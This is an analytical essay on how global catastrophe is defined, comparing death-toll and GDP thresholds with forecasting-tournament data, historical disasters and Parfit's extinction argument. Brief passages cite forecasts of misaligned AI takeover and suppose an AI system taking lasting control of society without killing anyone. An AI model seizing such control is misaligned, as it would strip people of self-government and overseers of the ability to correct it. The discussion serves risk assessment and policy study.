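Nearly all these figures are powers of ten or simple fractions. Authors use historical precedent to narrow the choice to a range, then pick a round number within it. A point of no recovery would be a less arbitrary threshold, and some studies define a global catastrophe as an event that exceeds civilisation's resilience and causes its collapse. However, nobody knows how many deaths that would take. Willis and colleagues have only low confidence in anyone's understanding of whether humanity would recover from a collapse. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy describes a view on which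 humanity would eventually recover from anything short of extinction, which would make extinction the only threshold that matters for the very long term. Its own work also covers lesser catastrophes, which it describes in terms of "a significant fraction" of the world's population without specifying the fraction.

Even a definition of extinction involves choosing a number. Under the tournament's limit of 5,000 people, a tiny surviving population counts as extinct, although it could conceivably recover.

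### How the AI forecast changes with the line

In the tournament, the same people answered questions about AI at both levels. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* gives the median forecasts for AI, and the institute's summary, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, gives the median forecasts for all causes combined.

| Median forecast by 2100 | Catastrophe | Extinction | Catastrophe ÷ extinction |
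|---|---|---|---|
| AI, superforecasters | 2.1% | 0.38% | 5.5 |
| AI, AI experts | 12% | 3% | 4 |
| All causes, superforecasters | 9% | 1% | 9 |
| All causes, experts | 20% | 6% | 3.3 |

The experts' forecast for AI is 12 per cent at the catastrophe threshold and 3 per cent at the extinction threshold, and a journalist could truthfully report either. The choice of threshold also affects how far apart the two groups seem. For all causes, the experts' figure is about twice the superforecasters' for catastrophe and six times theirs for extinction.

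The date affects the estimates even more. The superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.01 per cent by 2030, 0.73 per cent by 2050 and 2.13 per cent by 2100, a more than 200-fold increase although the severity was the same. The AI experts' estimates for the same years were 0.35, 5 and 12 per cent.

The choice of threshold can determine whether a government ranks nuclear war or AI as the greater danger. At the 10 per cent threshold for catastrophe, the superforecasters' median probability was 4 per cent for nuclear war and 2.1 per cent for AI. At the extinction threshold, their median for nuclear war was only about 0.07 per cent, a fifth of their figure for AI. Dividing the extinction medians by the catastrophe medians is crude, but it implies that they gave an AI catastrophe a nearly one in five chance of ending in extinction, compared with about one in fifty for a nuclear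 catastrophe.

Karger and colleagues published the results in a journal in 2025, but the forecasts were made in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. They show clearly how much a definition matters, though they are dated as a guide to the risk from AI.

### Official definitions without a number

The US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022. Its definition of global catastrophic risk, now in the U.S. Code (2022), covers events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". An earlier version of the bill read "harm, set back, or destroy". The Act defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. Bostrom's concept is broader because it also includes a permanent loss of potential among survivors.

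A separate definition of "catastrophic incident" sets a much lower threshold, which a bad hurricane might meet. It covers any disaster with "extraordinary levels of casualties or damage", mass evacuations, or severe disruption to things such as the economy, government functions or "national morale".

The lack of a number does little harm here because the Act requires officials to study threats. The Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency must coordinate an assessment and report to Congress, first within a year and then every ten years. They can assess the threats the Act lists as examples, including nuclear war, severe pandemics, supervolcanoes and emerging technologies, without first agreeing on how many deaths would make an event a catastrophe. Officials would have much more difficulty if the same wording obliged a company to halt a project.

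For the assessment under the Act, Willis and colleagues interpreted the definition through four kinds of consequence: deaths, damage to ecosystems, instability in economies and governments, and "reduced human capability", meaning losses of health, social ties or control over one's surroundings. They argue that a disaster with comparatively few deaths could still be catastrophic if it brought civil society to a halt. They also include slow processes, such as the gradual integration of AI into critical infrastructure.

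They do use numbers for deaths, which they sort into four bands: millions or fewer, tens of millions, hundreds of millions, and billions or more. They mostly describe other consequences in words, such as "significant degradation" of an ecosystem. Verbal grades better reflect the variety of possible disasters, but two analysts could easily disagree about what is significant.

Willis and colleagues also decline to make probabilities their main result. They argue that the evidence for many of the risks is too sparse, and that the processes behind an asteroid impact and an AI disaster are so different that comparing their probabilities would hide more than it revealed. They call the likelihood of an AI-enabled catastrophe deeply uncertain. They may well be right, but an official who can fund work on only one of these two risks still has to compare them.

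### Is an arbitrary line better than none?

A fixed definition of catastrophe, even with an arbitrary threshold, spares forecasters from arguing over what counts as one, much as a fixed voting age avoids arguments about each voter's maturity. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger argued that disagreements in such a complicated field are much harder to discuss without a reference set of probabilities.

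The tournament's results support him. After four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, neither group had materially changed the other's views. The disagreement was therefore real, and it couldn't have been about the meaning of "catastrophe", because both groups had answered the same question.

Without a shared threshold, it is often impossible to tell whether forecasts differ because of opinion or definition. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25 per cent, assuming that no other catastrophe came before advanced AI. A reader of *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked how to interpret this alongside the XPT tournament's much lower figures. Part of the gap is surely a difference of opinion. But an AI takeover might kill fewer than 10 per cent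 of people, or nobody, and the tournament would not have counted it as a catastrophe. Nobody can work out how much of the gap comes from the definition unless the same forecasters answer both questions.

A fixed threshold also lets people settle disputes afterwards about whether an event short of extinction was a global catastrophe. Counting deaths over five years is much easier than agreeing on whether the event "set back" civilisation.

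A clear threshold can give silly answers. Suppose a pandemic killed 9 per cent of humanity, or about 750 million people, in five years. It would have killed more people than any other event in history, yet a forecaster who had confidently predicted a catastrophe would score worse than one who had predicted none. Readers can also give the number more authority than was ever claimed for it, as happened with Bostrom and Ćirković's example.

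These are good reasons not to rely on a single threshold, but I don't think they justify giving up numbers, since forecasters can use several thresholds at once.

The tournament asked about two death thresholds, and Samotsvety forecasters used a third, more than a million deaths in a year, in *How likely are various precursors of existential risk*. Having forecasts at each threshold makes the reversal between nuclear war and AI useful for understanding how the two dangers differ. But adding death thresholds does not help with the case that worried Willis and colleagues, in which government and society break down and comparatively few people die.

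## Does a death toll measure the loss?

The share of a population killed can serve as a measure of the lives lost, the collapse of the institutions that kept everyone else alive, or the loss of humanity's future. These losses often don't rise and fall together, so a threshold of 10 or 15 per cent isn't a good proxy for all of them. Some societies have lost two-fifths of their people and kept functioning, while others have lost a smaller share and collapsed.

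Some definitions of collapse don't mention deaths. According to Roman, in *Theories and Models*, the anthropologist Joseph Tainter defines it as a rapid and significant loss of socio-political complexity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that to measure this kind of loss, an analyst would have to list the functions that matter, estimate how far each has fallen, and decide what would count as restoring them. Counting deaths is much simpler, so it matters how often a death toll misrepresents the loss.

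### Five historical losses

| Loss | Share of population lost | Period | Institutions | Time for the population to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death, Europe | 30–50%, perhaps far less in some regions | 1347–52 | Mostly survived | Up to two centuries for the average city |
| Indigenous peoples of the Americas | About 90% | 1492 to about 1600 | Largest states destroyed | About 350 years for the hemisphere; never for many peoples |
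| Irish famine | About 12% (9–18%) | 1845–52 | Survived | Not yet |
| Paraguay | 9–69% | 1864–70 | Government destroyed, capital occupied | About 30 years on the high estimates |
| Cambodia | 21% (15–28%) | 1975–79 | Almost all dismantled | About a decade |

*The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2020) puts average mortality at about 40 per cent across 274 European localities. Izdebski, Guzowski and colleagues (2022), in *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe*, doubt that the well-documented places were typical. They studied ancient pollen from 261 lakes and wetlands, reasoning that if half the farm workers had died, grain fields would have shrunk and scrub would have spread. Cereal pollen fell sharply in parts of Scandinavia, France and central Italy, but in Ireland, Iberia and much of central and eastern Europe, farming carried on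 or expanded.

Even where the plague was worst, it left buildings, tools and livestock intact, and most governments survived. The English authorities were capping wages by 1349, and England and France were fighting in earnest again by 1355. A society that can do these things has not collapsed in Tainter's sense. In the long run, the shortage of workers helped to end serfdom in western Europe. *Pandemics and Cities* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2022) found that cities regained their populations within two centuries on average, and that those on coasts and rivers grew fastest.

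Cambodia lost a smaller share of its people but far more of its institutions. Heuveline (2015), in *The boundaries of genocide*, simulated the country's population 10,000 times between the censuses of 1962 and 1998. In the median result, 1.9 million more people died under Pol Pot's Khmer Rouge regime than would have been expected in normal times. The regime closed the only medical school and wrecked the rest of the education system. *Is enhancing the professionalism of healthcare providers critical to tackling antimicrobial resistance* reports that 45 doctors, 26 pharmacists and 28 dentists were alive in 1979, and that no professors of any subject were left in the country. The population was back at its 1975 level by about 1990, but Cambodia still has only 1.1 doctors per 10,000 people, against a regional average of 7.7, according to *Strengthening Faculty Development through Regional and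 Global Collaboration*.

The Irish famine had nearly the opposite pattern. It killed about a million people out of roughly 8.5 million, while Parliament, the courts and the railways kept working. Government soup kitchens fed some three million people a day in the summer of 1847, until ministers closed them that autumn and left relief to local taxpayers. At least another million people emigrated, and emigration continued for generations. Just over seven million people live on the island today, fewer than the 8.2 million counted in the 1841 census.

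Historians disagree about how much of its population Paraguay lost in its war against Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay. Vera Blinn Reber estimated in 1988 that it lost between 9 and 19 per cent. Thomas Whigham and Barbara Potthast, using a rediscovered census of 1870, put the figure at 60 to 69 per cent. Nobody disputes that the war killed the president, brought down the government and left Brazilian troops in the capital until 1876.

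Estimates of the population of the Americas in 1492 range from about 8 million to more than 100 million. Alexander Koch and colleagues (2019) put it at about 60 million and calculated that disease, war and forced labour had reduced it by 90 per cent by 1600, a loss of roughly a tenth of humanity. The Aztec and Inca states fell within about 40 years of Columbus's first voyage. Bostrom suggests that the European inventions behind the conquest could count as a black-ball event for the peoples who had not invented them. The hemisphere regained its 1492 population around the middle of the nineteenth century, but by then many of its inhabitants were descended from Europeans and Africans. Total population therefore does not show that many Indigenous nations never recovered.

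The famine in Ireland killed a smaller share of the country's population than the Cambodian regime did, but Ireland's population has taken far longer to recover. The disasters in Ireland, Paraguay and Cambodia ruined whole countries, yet each killed less than 0.1 per cent of the world's population at the time. None of them would meet a threshold of 10 or 15 per cent of humanity.

### Who dies, and who is left to help

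A total also doesn't show who died. Before the Black Death, at least 363 European cities had Jewish communities. Jedwab and colleagues report that during the plague, Christians who blamed Jews for the disease killed or expelled half of these communities. The deaths barely change the overall toll, but for European Jews the killings and expulsions were a catastrophe separate from the plague. In Cambodia, men and boys accounted for two-thirds of the excess deaths.

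The estimated loss also depends on the period counted. About a fifth of Cambodians died under the Khmer Rouge. Heuveline's earlier analysis in *The Demographic Analysis of Mortality Crises* covered the whole decade from 1970, which included a civil war and American bombing, and put the loss at about a third of the 1970 population. The two figures use different data and methods, but much of the gap comes from when the counting starts.

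Suppose one of two disasters strikes today's world. In the first, an illness kills 15 per cent of people, spread evenly over every country and occupation. That is 1.245 billion deaths, and every hospital, ministry and power station loses about one worker in seven. In the second, only 0.5 per cent die, or 41.5 million people, but they include almost everyone who knows how to run an electricity grid, a water system, a major port or a national government.

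The even loss kills 30 times as many people, but most institutions could probably keep going with their remaining staff. Rodriguez, in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, cites an expert who said some specialists expect the world economy to fail when 40 per cent of people are dead or not working. The even loss, at 15 per cent, is well below that. After the concentrated loss, the power could fail within days, followed by water pumps and food deliveries. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examines a similar dependence. Without farming, it might be technically possible to feed large populations on food grown from microbes, but only if people could still run factories and supply chains.

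The concentrated loss might eventually exceed 15 per cent too, once people began to die of thirst and hunger, but by then the threshold would be useless as a warning. The experts' knowledge would not vanish completely, because manuals, trainees and retired engineers would remain. After Cambodia lost several hundred doctors, less than 0.01 per cent of its population, it relied on the knowledge that remained. *Evolution of policies on human resources for health* records that health managers there remembered a slogan from the 1980s, "the one with more knowledge trained the one with no knowledge". This method put one or two workers with some training into village clinics, but quality varied widely.

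It also had outside help. Foreign doctors and technicians filled some of the gaps in the 1980s, according to Country Studies' *The Society and Its Environment*, and the number of international aid organisations in the country grew from 23 in 1988 to 164 by the mid-1990s. A worldwide disaster might leave nobody to send help, so national disasters may make recovery from a global loss of the same percentage look easier than it would be.

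### Parfit's 99 and 100 per cent

In the last chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and one that kills everyone (summarised in the EA Forum's *Derek Parfit*). He expected most people to see the greatest difference between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent, but he thought the difference between 99 and 100 per cent was far greater. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth may stay habitable for a billion more. If the survivors could rebuild, nearly all of human history could still lie ahead, whereas extinction would rule out that future.

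The argument poses a problem for a threshold of 10 or 15 per cent, because a disaster below the threshold can have a greater expected loss than one that meets it. Let *L* be the value of all the lives now in progress and *V* the value of all future lives. If a disaster kills a share *s* of humanity and has a probability *q* of ending humanity's future, the expected loss is roughly *sL* + *qV*. Suppose *V* is 1,000 times *L*. A disaster that kills 15 per cent of humanity then destroys 0.15*L* in present lives, and a 0.015 per cent chance of losing the future is an equal expected loss. A disaster that killed 1 per cent and had a one in a thousand chance of leading to extinction would be almost seven times as bad as one that killed 15 per cent and was certain to be followed by recovery.

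On this view, a 15 per cent death toll matters mainly as a clue to *q*, and the historical cases suggest it is a weak one. But Parfit's conclusion depends on humanity having a long future. If humanity faced a one in five chance of extinction every century whatever anyone did, its expected future would be only about five centuries, and *V* might be roughly five times *L*. The chance of losing that future would then have to reach 3 per cent for the expected loss to match the loss from the deaths.

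Some philosophers reject the extra weight on future people. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, replies to Jeff McMahan, who shares the intuition that extinction is uniquely bad. Roberts argues that if a couple decides against a third child, the world is no worse for it, other things being equal. If the same holds for all the people who would never exist after an extinction, *V* drops out of the sum. Killing the last 1 per cent would then add 83 million deaths to 8.2 billion, and the share killed would be very nearly the right measure.

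Most people seem to judge Parfit's comparison as he predicted they would. Researchers put versions of it to 1,251 members of the British public, and in the plainest one the intermediate disaster killed 80 per cent of humanity. The British Psychological Society reported that fewer than a quarter said the step from 80 to 100 per cent was worse than the step from none to 80. That last step killed a fifth of humanity, compared with 1 per cent in Parfit's version, so immediate deaths gave people more reason to choose it, but most still didn't. A government that set its threshold by deaths would therefore be closer to public opinion than one that considered only extinction, although the survey doesn't refute Parfit's own view.

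### Would civilisation recover?

Parfit's comparison assumes that the surviving 1 per cent could rebuild. Rodriguez tested that assumption with three imagined disasters and judged extinction within about a generation exceedingly unlikely if 50 per cent of people died, very unlikely if 90 per cent died and fairly unlikely if 99.99 per cent died. The two more severe cases also included damaged infrastructure and a much colder climate.

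Rodriguez reasons that food stocks and other supplies could keep some survivors alive for one to ten years after a collapse, long enough to learn to farm or fish. Between one and two billion people are already subsistence farmers. The survivors would live in scattered groups, so one failed harvest would not kill them all. If 8 million survivors formed 800 groups of 10,000, and each group had a 99 per cent chance of dying out, the chance of all of them dying out would be 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. Rodriguez places the point at which extinction becomes more likely than not between 8,000 and 80,000 survivors.

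The multiplication works only if the groups' fates are independent, as Rodriguez acknowledges. A worldwide crop failure or a lingering pathogen would threaten all the groups at once, so the true probability of extinction would be higher than the product. Some of the people she consulted were also more pessimistic about the initial collapse. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book on rebuilding civilisation, and several academics at Princeton think collapse is likely even if half of humanity or fewer died, because modern supply networks are efficient but fragile. Manheim hypothesises that technological progress may make such fragility inevitable.

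Humanity could also survive a catastrophe without recovering from it. In a separate draft, Rodriguez guessed that regaining today's technology would take 100 to 3,700 years, or 1,000 to 33,000 on pessimistic assumptions. She compared these periods with the rate at which natural disasters might wipe out humanity, about once in 870,000 years, and put the odds of recovery between 97 and 99.99 per cent, leaving out man-made dangers. Rodriguez has since warned that parts of the draft are probably wrong. She now thinks permanent stagnation is somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme warming could make farming harder for hundreds of thousands of years.

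Ladish (2020) is also optimistic and expects full recovery within a few decades to a couple of centuries, but thinks it would depend heavily on organised states. Jehn (2024) reviewed archaeological evidence that early farming populations usually took 100 to 500 years to recover from a decline. But those populations had little technology to lose, and no one has observed an industrial civilisation rebuild without outside help. Bostrom raises the possibility that, if an easily made weapon had caused the collapse, people would remember or rediscover it, and it would threaten the new civilisation as soon as they could make the parts.

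Preparation can improve recovery from a catastrophe without changing the number of deaths. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) models civilisations that collapse and recover, and treats the extent and speed of recovery as improvable in advance. Its examples of preparation include the seed vault on Svalbard, which holds over a million samples, and "recovery kits" of essential knowledge. If two worlds each lost 15 per cent of their people, the one with seeds, manuals and a working government might recover in decades, while the other could take centuries.

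### Infertility and tyranny

Suppose a virus made everyone permanently infertile and did no other harm. Without a cure, humanity would be extinct in little more than a century, though almost everyone would die at a normal age from ordinary causes. About 300 million people, or 3.6 per cent of the population, would die in the first five years. That is far below the tournament threshold of 10 per cent in five years, and hardly any of those deaths would be excess deaths.

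Cambodia shows on a small scale how a death toll leaves out births that a catastrophe prevents. Heuveline estimates that births under the Khmer Rouge fell 358,000 short of the number expected at normal fertility, and he reports this shortfall separately from the 1.9 million excess deaths. The 1948 Genocide Convention includes measures intended to prevent births among the acts that can constitute genocide, so international law has long recognised that people can destroy a group without killing its members.

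Bostrom thinks permanent tyranny could amount to an existential catastrophe, but it is harder to assess because the whole population might survive and even grow. An AI system could produce a similar result by taking lasting control of society without killing anyone.

During the Cold War, people argued about whether it was better to be "red or dead", that is, to live under Soviet rule or to die in a nuclear war. McMahan (1986) objected that this comparison was too narrow because it ignored people in other countries and future generations. Considering future generations makes a nuclear war that might cause extinction look much worse, but it also makes a tyranny look worse if it would last forever, since every later generation would live under it. A death toll would count the people killed in the war but leave out the harm of living under the tyranny.

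The worst tyrannies have usually killed many people, so a death count would often identify them. It would miss a regime so secure that it had little need to kill, which is the kind most likely to be permanent.

### Why count deaths anyway

The main practical reason for using deaths is that investigators can count them. In an interview with The Phnom Penh Post, Heuveline described a death toll as "a zero/one thing", because a person is either alive or dead, whereas the social impact of the Khmer Rouge has no unit to count.

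The counts themselves are also open to dispute. Before Heuveline's study, nine estimates of Cambodia's death toll ranged from 741,000 to 3.3 million, and only five fell within his 95 per cent interval. The bottom of that interval implies that the regime killed 13.4 per cent of the people at risk, so even decades later demographers cannot be sure that Cambodia would have met a national threshold of 15 per cent. *The violent death toll from the Iraq War* uses a single survey to estimate 200,000 violent deaths, or 140,000 if deaths without a certificate are excluded.

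Errors of this size are tolerable for most thresholds, because they matter only when the plausible range of deaths includes the threshold, and investigators can report that range. Nobody has a comparable estimate for lost trust or lost prospects.

Deaths are also terrible whatever happens afterwards. If 1.2 billion people died and every institution recovered within a year, it would still be by far the deadliest event in history, and few people would deny that it was a catastrophe. A death count gives every person the same weight. A threshold that gave extra weight to engineers and ministers might predict collapse better, but it would treat the death of a farmer or a child as a smaller loss. Lawmakers can keep that equality and still cover infertility or tyranny by making a large death toll sufficient, but not necessary, for an event to count as a catastrophe.

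## Does a fall in GDP measure the loss?

Bostrom's other benchmark for civilisational devastation is a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting more than a decade. Gross domestic product is the market value of everything an economy produces for final use in a year. Statisticians count bread but not the flour used to make it, to avoid counting the flour twice, and they correct for inflation when they compare years. Most government services have no market price, so statisticians count them at roughly what they cost to provide, which means that a nurse and a secret policeman on the same salary add about the same amount to GDP.

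GDP leaves out unpaid work such as cooking and childcare at home, as well as leisure, health, liberty and who gets the income. It also doesn't count the loss of existing wealth. If an earthquake flattens a city, the lost production reduces GDP, but the loss of the houses themselves doesn't, and rebuilding them later adds to it.

Total GDP also falls when people die. If half the world's workers died and the survivors each produced as much as before, output would halve even though the survivors would be no poorer on average. To that extent, the GDP benchmark counts deaths a second time.

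These gaps matter less when GDP falls by half than in everyday comparisons between countries, because people choosing longer holidays would not halve an economy's output. The unclear baseline for measuring the fall is a bigger problem.

### Below the old level or below the old path

Bostrom doesn't specify a baseline for the fall in output. His threshold could mean that output falls below half of what it was before the event (the level reading) or below half of what it would have been by then without the event (the path reading). The two readings often give the same result when economies grow at 3 per cent a year, but they can give opposite results at the growth rates that some people predict with advanced AI.

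On the level reading, if a disaster halves output and growth then resumes at its old rate *g*, output regains its old level after ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*) years. That is about 23 years at 3 per cent growth and about 2.6 years at 30 per cent, so the same halving undoes many more years of progress in the slower-growing economy. Recovery takes less than a decade if growth exceeds 7.2 per cent.

This is the generous reading, in which the reduction "lasts" until output returns to its original level. On a stricter reading, output must stay below half that level for the whole decade. A fall of 51 per cent would then not count even at 3 per cent growth, because output would be back above half within a year. The initial fall would have to exceed 63 per cent at 3 per cent growth, and 96 per cent at 30 per cent growth. A world growing at 30 per cent could lose nine-tenths of its output and still not meet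 the definition, because output would be back above half in a little over six years.

This assumes that growth resumes at once. A disaster that destroyed the chip factories or killed the people who run them might also end the rapid growth, and the fall in GDP could then easily last a decade.

The path reading has the opposite fault, because it can show a large loss when nobody has become poorer. If growth stops for *d* years and then resumes at its old rate *g*, output stays at 1 ÷ (1 + *g*)^*d* of its former path. With 30 per cent growth and a three-year stop, that is 1 ÷ 1.3³, or about 0.46. Output is then about 54 per cent below its former path for as long as it remains three years behind, which could be forever. Yet ten years after the pause began, output would be more than six times what it was at the start.

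So if AI were driving growth of 30 per cent a year, a three-year moratorium to make it safer would itself count as civilisational devastation. That is an absurd result for a definition meant to justify precautions, and Bostrom himself favours slowing some dangerous technologies. A moratorium would more plausibly cut growth to an ordinary 3 per cent than to zero. GDP after three years would still be 50.3 per cent lower than it would have been without the moratorium, though slight catch-up growth afterwards would bring the shortfall below half.

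Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, modelled a milder restriction for RAND. One simulated economy limits AI to tools that assist people, and the other allows autonomous agents that can do tasks at least as well as people. By 2045 the economy with agents is about 3.6 times as large, so the restricted economy is 72 per cent smaller. However, the median gap in growth is 2.6 percentage points a year, compared with an average of 3.8, and compounding the median gap over 20 years gives a shortfall of only about 40 per cent. Whether the policy counts as devastation therefore depends on how one summarises the simulations.

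Sytsma also assumes that the economy with agents has solved its safety problems. But people would impose a moratorium because they doubted that, and without one, the disaster it is meant to prevent might happen.

A defender of the path reading could reply that Bostrom's definition covers only a "destructive event", and a moratorium destroys nothing. That would probably exclude moratoriums, but classification would then depend less on the number, because someone must first decide which shortfalls are destructive. Forecasting errors are harder to exclude. If everyone expected annual growth of 30 per cent and the economy grew by 3 per cent, output would be about half the forecast after three years. An analyst who suspected some hidden harm, such as sabotage of research, would have no direct way to distinguish its effects from a forecasting error.

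Bostrom's comparison with the Great Depression favours the level reading, because output actually fell during the Depression. He adds that it mostly recovered within a few years.

### How fast would growth have to be?

The two readings diverge this sharply only if growth becomes very fast, and most economists doubt that it will. In theory, AI could cause such growth by automating research, which would raise output and so fund more research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues simulated this loop with software research fully automated and 5 per cent automation elsewhere, and growth became explosive within six years (*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, 2026). Jones and Tonetti, however, argue that "weak links", the tasks that machines still do badly, would hold back growth in the rest of the economy (*Past Automation and Future A.I*, 2026).

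Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, quote a prediction by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner that growth could reach 30 per cent a year or more in the coming decade. They agree that standard growth theory allows this, but they think growth above 10 per cent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and 4 to 5 per cent is a more reasonable baseline. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 economists for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Assuming rapid AI progress, their median forecast for US growth in 2050 was 3.5 per cent, with an 80 per cent chance that it would be between 1 and 7 per cent. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes an "extreme" scenario in which US growth reaches 15 per cent by 2030, but attaches no probability to it.

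| Annual growth | Who discusses a rate near this | Years of growth undone when output halves | Shortfall from path after three years of no growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Forecasting Research Institute's economists | 23.4 | 8% |
| 5% | Moll and Imas, upper end of baseline | 14.2 | 14% |
| 10% | Moll and Imas, as extremely unlikely to be exceeded soon | 7.3 | 25% |
| 15% | Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | 5.0 | 34% |
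| 30% | Aschenbrenner, quoted by Moll and Imas | 2.6 | 54% |

The third column also gives the length of pause that would leave output 50 per cent below its path. The pause would have to last five years at 15 per cent growth and more than 23 years at 3 per cent. The top of the economists' range is just below 7.2 per cent, so if they are right, an economy that lost half its output would need more than a decade to regain its old level, and the generous level reading would work much as Bostrom presumably intended. If Aschenbrenner is right, that reading would miss enormous losses.

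People who bet on growth have to agree on the baseline in advance. Moll and Imas point to a bet that US output per head will grow by less than 15 per cent in every year through 2033. The terms measure growth from the previous peak, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026). Without that clause, if an economy lost 30 per cent of its output and then regained a little over half the loss, the bet would be decided the same way as if AI had transformed the economy.

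### Depression, transition and war

World output has never halved in recorded history, so the benchmark can only be tested on smaller falls and on single countries. The figures for Russia and Ukraine are official estimates, and those for Austria come from the economic historian Angus Maddison.

| Case | Fall in output | Back at old level | Mortality | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced countries, 1929–32 | 17% | 1936 | Fell in the United States | Democracy survived in the United States and Britain, collapsed in Germany |
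| Russia, 1990–98 | About 43% | 2007 | Men's life expectancy fell by about 6 years by 1994 | Soviet state dissolved, Russian state survived |
| Ukraine, 1990–99 | About 59% | Not yet | Life expectancy fell by about 3 years by 1995 | New state formed, power changed hands peacefully |
| Austria, 1944–45 | 59% | Early 1950s | Most war deaths came before the fall | Republic restored |

The Great Depression cut world output by 15 per cent or less, but the fall was deeper in the rich countries. Crafts and Fearon (2010), in *Lessons from the 1930s Great Depression*, put it at 17 per cent for the advanced countries and 27 per cent for the United States, and both had regained their 1929 level by 1936. Much of the American fall was in investment, which dropped from $16.2 billion to $0.3 billion, while consumer spending fell by 18 per cent. The slump looks much longer on the path reading. If the advanced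 countries had grown by 3 per cent a year after 1929, their output in 1938 would have been 30 per cent above the 1929 level. It was only 5 per cent above, about 19 per cent short of that path.

The Depression doesn't seem to have killed many Americans. Tapia Granados and Diez Roux (2009), in *Life and death during the Great Depression*, found that US mortality fell at almost every age between 1930 and 1933. Suicides rose, but they made up less than 2 per cent of deaths. Bruckner, Ima and colleagues (2018), in *Race and life expectancy in the United States in the Great Depression*, extended the pre-1930 trend in life expectancy and found that the overall gain was not unusual, so the slump may not have saved lives overall, although non-white Americans gained more than the trend implied.

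The political damage was much worse in some countries than in others. De Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke found in *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s* that a bad economy raised the vote for far-right parties, especially in countries with a short history of democracy or on the losing side of the First World War. German output fell by about 16 per cent, much less than American output. The Nazi vote share rose from under 3 per cent in 1928 to 37 per cent in July 1932, and within a year Germany was a dictatorship.

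Russia's fall in output in the 1990s coincided with a large rise in deaths. Men's life expectancy dropped from about 64 years in 1990 to under 58 in 1994. *US exceptionalism?*, a comparison of midlife mortality between countries, reports that the increase across the former socialist countries affected people of working age and included deaths linked to drugs, alcohol and suicide. But Russian life expectancy began to recover after 1994 while output was still falling, and cheap alcohol probably explains part of the earlier rise in deaths. Life expectancy also fell less in Ukraine than in Russia, although Ukraine's output fell further.

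Ukraine is the closest peacetime case to Bostrom's benchmark. Its output was below half the 1990 level from 1995 to 2002, about eight years, so it narrowly fails the strict version of the level reading. It easily passes the generous version, because output has still not returned to the 1990 level. The official figures probably exaggerate the fall, because they left out a lot of unrecorded trade, and some of the lost Soviet output was weapons and shoddy goods that nobody would have chosen to buy. The state also did not collapse. Ukraine's president lost an election in 1994 and left office, and the country adopted a new constitution in 1996.

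Austria's GDP was an even worse guide to what was happening there, because anyone who had only the GDP figures would have placed the catastrophe in 1945, which was the wrong year. Nazi Germany annexed the country in March 1938, and output grew by about 13 per cent that year and again the next. Over the following years the Nazis murdered about 65,000 Austrian Jews, and about a quarter of a million Austrian soldiers died. Output stayed well above its 1937 level until 1944, then fell by 59 per cent in 1945. The hardship that year was real, and official rations in Vienna provided under 1,000 calories a day in the summer, but it was also the year in which the Allies drove out the Nazis and Austrians held free elections again.

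### Small shares of output that everything depends on

Measuring a loss at market prices gives more weight to people who can spend more. Sub-Saharan Africa has roughly 1.3 billion inhabitants, slightly more than 15 per cent of humanity, but produces only about 2 per cent of world output, or between 3 and 4 per cent after adjusting for its lower prices. A disaster there could meet Bostrom's threshold for deaths and still reduce world GDP by no more than about 4 per cent, if other regions kept producing as before.

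Prices can mislead about essential goods too. A price reflects what one more unit is worth to a buyer, and one more loaf is worth little when there is plenty of bread. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that farming has shrunk to less than 1 per cent of US GDP because farmers became vastly more productive and people did not want to eat much more. Losing every US harvest would do far more harm than that share suggests.

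Estimating an economic effect from a sector's share of GDP works much better for gains than for losses. *From AI boom to economic bust* (The Korea Times, 2026) argues that if AI doubled productivity in sectors worth 20 per cent of the economy, total output would rise by only 20 per cent. That is a sensible upper limit on the gain, but the same method can misstate a loss by a factor of 30 or more.

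The model that Korinek and colleagues use for AI shows why. They assume that tasks are hard to substitute for one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. If the same is true of an input that normally accounts for a share *w* of output, and its supply falls to a fraction *x* of normal while everything else stays the same, output falls to 1 ÷ (1 − *w* + *w*/*x*) of its former level.

Electricity accounts for roughly 2 per cent of US GDP. If *w* is 0.02 and a failure cuts the supply by 90 per cent, output falls by 15 per cent, compared with the 1.8 per cent that the share suggests. If the cut is 99 per cent, output falls by two-thirds. But an unlimited supply would raise output by only 2 per cent. Jones (2026) draws the same contrast for AI in general in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Weak links slow the benefits, but they can make the harm worse because an attacker has to break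 only one.

The size of the loss depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution. Korinek and colleagues report estimates for tasks, some below one and some above, and with an elasticity above one an economy could manage without the input altogether. During the first days of a blackout the elasticity must be close to zero, since a hospital can't replace its power supply with extra staff. Over several years it would be higher, because people could build generators and move factories.

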